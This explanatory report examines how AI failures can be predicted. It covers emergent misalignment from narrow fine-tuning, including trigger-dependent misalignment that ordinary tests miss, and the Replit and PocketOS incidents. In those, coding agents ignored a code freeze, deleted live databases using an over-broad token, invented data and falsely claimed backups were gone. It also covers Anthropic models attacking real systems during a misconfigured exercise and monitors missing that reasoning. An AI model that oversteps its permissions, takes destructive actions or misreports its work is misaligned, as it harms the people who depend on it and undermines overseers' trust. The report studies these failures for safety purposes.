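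The control with the harmless purpose is also less reliable in small models. When Nadaf repeated it in one, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the version for a security course. Insecure code had only a weak effect in that model, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o. But it does mean that developers shouldn't rely on a stated good purpose to make bad data safe.

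Together, the replications support the prediction that narrow training on harmful advice will probably make a model behave worse on other subjects, but they don't support using one model's rate of bad behaviour to predict another's. Even an accurate rate would hide differences that matter in use. Domingues and colleagues scored eight types of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways.

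### Testing a fine-tuned model

A developer can partly avoid the need for a forecast by testing the model during training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, models had usually learned the task before they became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate stages, so they made each training step much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Stopping early worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment on their main test appeared before the models had learned most of the task.

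Their "safe" stopping points may also depend partly on how sensitive the test was. Evans reported that the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code appeared very early and grew gradually, so a model that shows no significant difference may still have changed a little.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can make misalignment harder to detect. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. Other experiments found similar results with further training on good data and with prompts that excused the bad behaviour. The models passed ordinary tests, but misalignment returned when a question resembled the original bad examples.

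A company could therefore test its new cooking assistant on hundreds of general questions and miss the problem. Evans told 80,000 Hours that inspecting a network's insides doesn't yet detect misalignment well enough to replace such tests. He recommends testing a very wide range of situations and following up any answer that seems slightly worse than it should be.

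## Coding agents acting on live systems

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but a coding agent runs commands itself as it writes software. If it has access to a company's live database, it can delete the data before anyone has read the command. Two agents did this within ten months, and both owners published detailed accounts.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and letting the agent write it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin caught the agent covering up bugs with invented data and reports. By the ninth day he had imposed a code freeze, which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue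 during code freeze* quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

That day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands without asking after its database queries came back empty. When Lemkin asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

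The agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for both development and the finished app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the platform didn't enforce it. On 20 July Lemkin complained publicly that no one could enforce a freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke another one.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025), and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools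 and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin told the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop changing code, but in The Register's report the eleven warnings seem to be about the invented data. In both accounts, the agent did not follow the instruction even after he repeated it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

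The agent found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage for customer data at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held PocketOS's live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

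Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its standing instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. In a message Crane calls a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deleted its backups.

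On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms couldn't look up who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

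TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. The recovery supports that view, since the same request would have done little harm if Railway had already applied the delay it used on its website to requests from programs.

### Knocking over the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described this kind of failure under the name "negative side effects". In its example, a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A goal that covers only one part of the surroundings implicitly treats the rest as unimportant. An agent that destroys a company's bookings while trying to fix a login problem fits the description well.

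Neither incident matches the vase example exactly. Nobody has told the robot anything about vases, whereas Lemkin had told his agent to change nothing. The PocketOS agent, if its explanation is right, misidentified what it was deleting, more like a robot that mistakes the vase for rubbish.

In a closer example from the 2016 paper, Amodei, Olah and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. The agent's access to a token that could delete everything in PocketOS's account was a similar risk. Limiting the agents' access would have prevented both deletions without anyone needing to predict which command would go wrong.

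By April 2026 there was also plenty of recent evidence. Newspapers had covered the Replit deletion. Crane lists several earlier failures of Cursor's agent. In one, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, which led a Cursor employee to acknowledge a critical bug in December 2025. Experienced developers told TechTarget that the Replit deletion hadn't surprised them, although they said so afterwards. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this", so the company had apparently tested for something similar. Developers can test an agent with simulated tools, but only in situations someone has thought to simulate.

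PocketOS had a separate testing environment, the most obvious precaution to take after the Replit case, but the agent got past it with a token meant for web domains. In early 2026 anyone could have predicted that a coding agent would soon delete some company's live data. Predicting this particular deletion required knowing where the token was and what it could do, and Crane himself didn't know what it could do.

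### A simulation with a real internet connection

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked, so the test was partly at fault.

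The models' behaviour also contributed. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

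Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's "panic" and the PocketOS agent's "confession". A model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text, and they can be wrong about the cause.

Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults before and does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But it writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate them". It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits, and its staff had not realized that such a task would make the faults so severe.

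Even when the task was known, the outcome of a single run was uncertain. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30%.

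### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect surprises like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems produce accidents because of how they are organised. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time or slack for anyone to step in.

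In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

The PocketOS deletion fits this argument closely. It required five conditions, which combined within nine seconds: mismatched credentials, a token left in a file, a permission broader than its owner realised, deletion that took effect immediately, and backups on the same volume as the data. Most of these had caused no trouble by themselves, and Railway had documented at least one of them.

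Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected combinations of faults from those in which one part fails and the consequences follow in an expected order. The Replit deletion fits the second kind better, because an unreliable agent had permission to change a live database. Anyone who knew about the shared database could have predicted the result.

Anthropic's incidents were complex but not tightly coupled. The models had been told there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to dismiss signs that there was. The test's designers clearly hadn't intended this interaction. But each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, which left ample time for a person or a monitoring program to intervene. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

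Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because each one makes the system more complex. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is evidence that his doubt does not apply to all software. The delay loosens the coupling and protects customers from any mistaken deletion, including one whose cause nobody has thought of. But it works only for actions that Railway can reverse, so it would not help an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered.

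### Consistent and random failures

If someone gave the PocketOS agent the same task again, it might ask for help instead of deleting the volume. The more an agent's failures vary between runs, the harder they are to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and they cite the Replit deletion as an example of a failure that seems random. They asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

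They gave models each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, added up over all tasks:

incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose an agent always fails the same 30% of tasks. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the right result is always 0. On the tasks it fails, the agent's average result is 1, so its bias² is 1 and its variance is 0. It makes no errors on the other tasks, so its variance there is also 0, and its incoherence is 0%.

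The erratic agent fails each task in 30% of runs. Its average result on each task is 0.3, so its bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. These add up to an error of 0.30, and its incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

Someone who has watched the consistent agent for long enough can predict all its failures. With the erratic agent, even a forecaster who knows the exact failure rate has an average squared error of 0.21, the same as for the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. This remaining error is the variance, which knowledge of the task can't remove.

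Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, questions about safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software and automated tests check the result. Their main figures use a measure of error other than the squared error above, but the different measures they tried gave similar patterns.

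The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. When Hägele and colleagues split these attempts into a longer and a shorter half, variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

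Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but the effect of size on how random those errors were depended on the difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest ones, the errors became more random or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining errors were increasingly random.

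Allowing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with the result about length, because a larger allowance may give a model more chance to correct itself, while an unusually long attempt within the same allowance may be a sign of trouble. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more. Averaging E answers cuts variance to 1/E of its original level and leaves bias unchanged. This is useful for exam questions, but it can't be applied to an agent's actions, such as deleting a database.

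Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Jennifer Kinne, who has worked in research safety and compliance at Harvard, objects to this inference in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). She accepts that results vary more on complex tasks but denies that "high variance" amounts to "incoherence", since variance measures how much outputs differ, not whether anything consistent lies behind them.

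Anthropic's incidents support the objection. Reruns of the same situation ended differently, so the variance was high, but Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise they had been given. A model that tries different methods can get different results while pursuing the same aim.

Kinne also argues that the method misses models whose answers stay consistent but gradually stop matching reality. The formula would count this drift as bias if someone kept the list of right answers up to date. Fixed benchmarks don't update their answers, so the criticism applies more to them than to the formula. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting this kind of drift, and so has an interest in the problem.

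The share can also mislead because it can rise as failures become rarer. For an agent that fails every task equally often, incoherence equals 1 minus the failure rate. An agent that fails in 80% of runs has an incoherence of 20%, and one that fails in 1% of runs has an incoherence of 99%. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the newer models misbehaved much less often than Claude Mythos 5, so their misbehaviour would count as more incoherent. A high share means that the remaining failures are hard to predict, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

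### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Several groups have tried to predict an agent's failures while it is still working, so that a user can stop a run that is likely to fail. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

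*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) showed that these scores can be misleading. In its example, an agent attempted each of two programming tasks ten times, and solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor could ignore what the agent is doing and give every run of the easier task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder task 0.9.

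Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half, adding 9. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

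A predictor can therefore score highly using mostly information about the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model by Ge and colleagues that used only properties of the tasks to predict success on SWE-bench tasks it hadn't seen. It scored 0.841 before the agent had done anything, and a version that used only the problem description scored 0.786. Such forecasts can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but they assign the same risk to every attempt at the same task.

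Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed over 150,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly, to separate hard tasks from unlucky runs. They calculated the AUROC across all runs, then again using only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. The table shows their results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models. A turn is one step of the agent's work.

| Information used | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
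|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that used no information from the current run had by far the best overall score. The others improved as the run went on, but fewer than half the runs lasted 20 turns, so the last row covers a different set of runs from the first. In about 67,000 runs by a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within a task stayed close to 0.5 even after 20 turns. Early predictions based on the acting model's internal activations were also weak.

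The "hot mess" also accounts for only a small share of the failures in these results. One collection covered 17 models and ten domains, and 58.2% of its runs failed. About 70% of the variation in outcomes was between different combinations of task and model, and the other 30% was between attempts at the same task by the same model. The total variance is 0.582 × 0.418 = 0.243, and 30% of that is 0.073. Dividing this by the failure rate gives an incoherence of about 13%. Most of these failures were therefore consistent, partly because the models almost never solved the hardest tasks. A forecaster who knew the task and the model could have predicted many of them.

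Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then estimated how accurate an early monitor must be to be worth acting on. With a fixed compute budget, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's score within a task was about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55, so they would often stop runs that were going to succeed. Using the budget on tasks the agent was more likely to solve worked better than stopping runs early.

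These studies count a run as a failure when the agent doesn't complete its task, so a run can count as a success if the agent fixes the credentials but also deletes the database. A program can prevent the deletion without an early forecast by recognising the request to delete a volume when the agent sends it. Anthropic found that the filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Its monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.

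## What records of reported incidents show

The incidents described so far became well known partly because they were dramatic, so they may not be typical. The AI Incident Database, run by a small non-profit, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository collect reports of AI failures more widely. Both rely mainly on news coverage, and their editors review each entry. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which have helped airlines avoid repeating each other's mistakes (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

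### Coding 499 incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, went through both databases by hand and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out a third source, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, because software compiles it automatically and its definition of an incident is broader.

For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure mode that contributed. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed someone was. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

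They ended up with 41 harms in 12 groups and 14 failure modes in four groups. The table shows the nine most common failure modes. The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have more than one failure mode.

| Failure mode | Where it arises | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Use | 198 | 39.7% |
| Problematic collection and use of data | Design | 86 | 17.2% |
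| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Use | 80 | 16.0% |
| Hallucination | Development and testing | 56 | 11.2% |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | Development and testing | 36 | 7.2% |
| Poor training data | Design | 25 | 5.0% |
| Improper use, such as not checking professional work | Use | 23 | 4.6% |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | Development and testing | 19 | 3.8% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | Development and testing | 13 | 2.6% |

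Failures of use contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. Failures of development and testing contributed to 118, failures of design to 112 and failures of release to 9. In many of the malicious cases, someone made a fake video or voice recording to impersonate an executive, promote a scam or put a real person into pornography.

The AI in those cases usually did what its user wanted, so it hadn't failed in Cummings's sense. A hospital that wants to know how its chatbot will malfunction learns little from a voice-cloning scam. It should look mainly at the 118 incidents from development and testing, nearly half of which involved hallucination.

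Failure modes also differed greatly by type of output. Hallucination was common in the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, video, audio and mixed output. The court filings with invented citations count under both hallucination and improper use, because the model invented the cases and the person filing hadn't checked them.

Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, and also found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. This is plausible, but the earlier analysis used language models to classify incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method. If the explanation is right, anyone who used the record of older AI to predict whom generative AI would harm would have been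 wrong.

### How much was new

Li and colleagues began with lists of harms that other researchers had published. While classifying the incidents, they found only one harm that was missing from those lists, and they call it "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is the flood of AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submission forms.

They based their list of failure modes on *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022), which drew on 283 earlier incidents to classify the ways AI products fail to work. They derived three narrower categories from its category of implementation failures: hallucination, failures of common sense and failures to comply with contextual norms. They also had to add failure modes for how people use AI, because so many of their incidents involved use.

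Researchers had foreseen malicious use before these additions. Raji and colleagues were writing about products that don't work, which excludes a convincing deepfake. But in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six groups. One group is malicious use, including disinformation, fraud and impersonation. Another is misinformation, including false information that causes material harm in fields such as medicine or law.

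The DeepMind list therefore predicted both the kind of failure behind *Mata v. Avianca* and its domain, law, 15 months before the lawyers filed the invented cases. It was less precise about the task, since its legal example is a person who breaks the law after receiving false advice rather than a lawyer who cites decisions that don't exist.

The list covers language models, so it is a poor test of whether people foresaw fake images, videos and voices. But those had precedents too. Li and colleagues cite, for example, a 2019 news story about fraudsters who used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice.

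Only six of the 499 incidents are labeled "unanticipated use", which probably understates how often developers misjudge what people will do with their products. The label applies when a developer failed to foresee a plausible use, and news stories seldom include what the developer had foreseen.

### Why the categories fit so well

A list that covers every incident is less impressive if its makers revised it while reading those incidents. Li and colleagues say they did this, and note that their work is more like a post-mortem than failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers can do before anything has failed. A stricter test would be to finalize the list first and then check how well it covers later incidents. An existing list of harms has already needed extending. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which is used to rate entries in the AI Incident Database, took ten categories from a scheme by Georgetown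 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

Broad categories can also hide new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues classify a chatbot that produces gibberish as failing to comply with contextual norms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, uses a similar label for systems introduced into settings where they violate expectations about age-appropriateness, supervision or consent. A safety team that predicted "violations of contextual norms" would have been right in both cases without knowing what to test for.

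The databases also give a distorted sample. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many sensational stories, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few problems that companies found in their own testing. People who secretly use AI at work or university have a reason not to report it. The percentages in the table therefore describe reported incidents, and a company can't use them as failure rates.

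Slow harms may never enter the record, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. If people gradually lose the habit of thinking a problem through because a chatbot does it for them, an editor has no single event to log. MIT cites worker displacement as another example of a harm its ratings miss.

### The record in 2026

The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025. By mid-November 2026 the incident identifiers on its site had reached 1828, though the exact total may differ. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

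The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. The OECD monitor lists about 18,935 "incidents & hazards", roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in the counts may reflect growth in AI and in reporting about it.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July into ten themes. The two largest are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence, with 25. But 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

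Most of the themes had appeared in earlier roundups, but some of the incidents would have been hard to imagine. Someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In South Korea, an apparently AI-generated picture misled officials searching for an escaped wolf. Both were new examples of familiar kinds of failure, since security researchers had long warned about adversarial prompts and fake images were already well known.

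Two 2026 analyses find that the mix of incidents has changed. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* examines a little over 200 incidents at work and identifies which traits of the AI didn't suit the task. Fast systems used to cause incidents, but "imaginative" ones have started to since 2022. Among the incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, violations of contextual norms became the most prominent failure mode in later years and peaked in 2024 and 2025. Neither trend is a rate, and the workplace study had so few early incidents that it merged the years from 2014 to 2020. Still, a forecaster extrapolating from pre-2022 workplace incidents would probably have paid too little attention to systems that make things up.

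The public record of AI agent incidents is especially incomplete. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a September Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents or more, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Atherton's theme for agents and cybersecurity has 11 entries for three months. Many of the incidents missing from it may have been too minor to qualify, but serious ones can also surface late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it classed as critical.

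### Learning from other people's incidents

On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass. Two days later a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in the same city. The AI Incident Database added both crashes between May and July, so its records could not have helped Coco avoid the second crash, but they could warn a company planning to put robots on the pavement in another city.

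The warning is less useful if nobody knows why a system failed. Richards and colleagues cite critics who argue that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistake. The database has invited companies to supply their own accounts since 2023, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had any official response. For example, a developer can learn that a helpline's chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet, but not why it did.

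Finding the relevant incident is also difficult. A popular model is involved in incidents across many unrelated uses, and the most useful precedent may involve a different model. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method that compares intended purposes rather than models. A language model writes a short statement of what each failed system was for, and software looks for similar statements among a company's planned uses. An incident in which one coding assistant produced unlicensed code can then serve as a warning about another. The method comes from Trustible, a company that sponsors the database and employs Kornilova. The article gives no test results, and it cautions that finding no match is not evidence of safety.

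Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a similar system and tested it. They collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. GPT-4o described every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system ranks old incidents for a new product with the formula

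relevance = σ( Σ βᵢ × mᵢ + β_text × similarity + b )

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 if they don't. The similarity term measures how alike their written descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights β came from training on 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. A match on type of technology adds 1.178 to the total, a match on field of use adds 1.058, and a match on how people interact with the product adds 0.489.

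Tang and colleagues tested the ranking on 50 products that weren't in the training data, comparing the system's top five incidents for each product with those from a baseline that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged the incidents without being told which method had produced them, and it chose the system's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, the system returned an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The baseline returned one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

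The advantage lasted even as autonomous agents rose from 1% of the products to 18%. The training data ended in October 2024, and on 150 products from the following 20 months, GPT-4o preferred the system's first choice 128 times (85.3%). GPT-4o placed all 755 later products in the original categories, but Tang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the categories were adequate.

GPT-4o both supplied the training ratings and judged the comparisons, so the system may have learned GPT-4o's preferences about incidents. One researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second checked those judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's 86% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but both researchers had helped to build the system.

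In a further study, 21 people with experience of AI used RiskLens to assess a product. They rated their revised plans for assessing its risks above their original ones on all 11 measures, but there was no control group, and spending an hour or two thinking about risk might have improved the plans without RiskLens. Their comments led the researchers to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. GPT-4o then preferred the system in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%, but it was now using criteria drawn from the same comments, so the rise doesn't show how much the new features helped.

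None of these tests checked whether a product later failed in the way its matched incidents suggested. RiskLens rates the likelihood of each failure, but nobody has compared those ratings with what happened. The collection could be used to do this, since it contains 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents that AIAAIC documented afterwards. A researcher could look for products that appear in those incidents and check whether the system had ranked a similar failure near the top. There might be few such products, because a small company's AI product can fail without anyone writing about it.

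## Predicting which tasks a model will fail

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that success on hard tasks is not a good reason to trust a language model with easier ones. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3913 and 92. A person who can do the first sum can also do the second, so people tend to trust a capable colleague with simple work.

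Researchers gave 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, along with practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. The models made more mistakes as the questions got harder, so difficulty was a useful guide to failure. But they also made mistakes on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the harder ones. The only clearly safe case was GPT-4 answering science questions of low to medium difficulty.

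The newer models also left fewer questions unanswered and gave wrong answers instead. People checking the answers missed many of these errors and did well only on easy sums and anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.

Those models are now out of date, and the study excluded models that use tools or reason at length, as leading models now do. More recent results suggest that errors have become rarer and easier to locate, at least in exams. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, reports near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that involved probability calculations or changing scientific knowledge. A doctor could learn to be careful with such questions, although the study warns against treating exam scores as evidence of clinical reliability.

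### Scoring what a question demands

Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study and the research programme *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, then worked with a larger group on ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for forecasting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in Nature. People find such forecasts difficult. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

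ADeLe first rates each question using eighteen rubrics. Each rubric describes one thing that a question can demand, with examples for every level from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate score from 0 to 100 shows how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75.

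As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. That means nearly everyone at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team hasn't yet checked these proportions against real people's answers.

GPT-4o assigned the scores to 16,108 questions. Five members of the team scored a sample by hand, and the scores they agreed on were close to GPT-4o's.

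The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher and calculate the model's success rate at each level. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile.

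An ordinary average depends on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of those science questions right, but if the test had repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would have dropped below 40% while its ability stayed at 4.3.

On some scales, including the one for finding details in a text, the models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2 and failed at level 5. This is closer to the safe region sought in the 2024 study. The curve for knowledge of social science was flatter, so that score alone is less useful for predicting where a model will fail.

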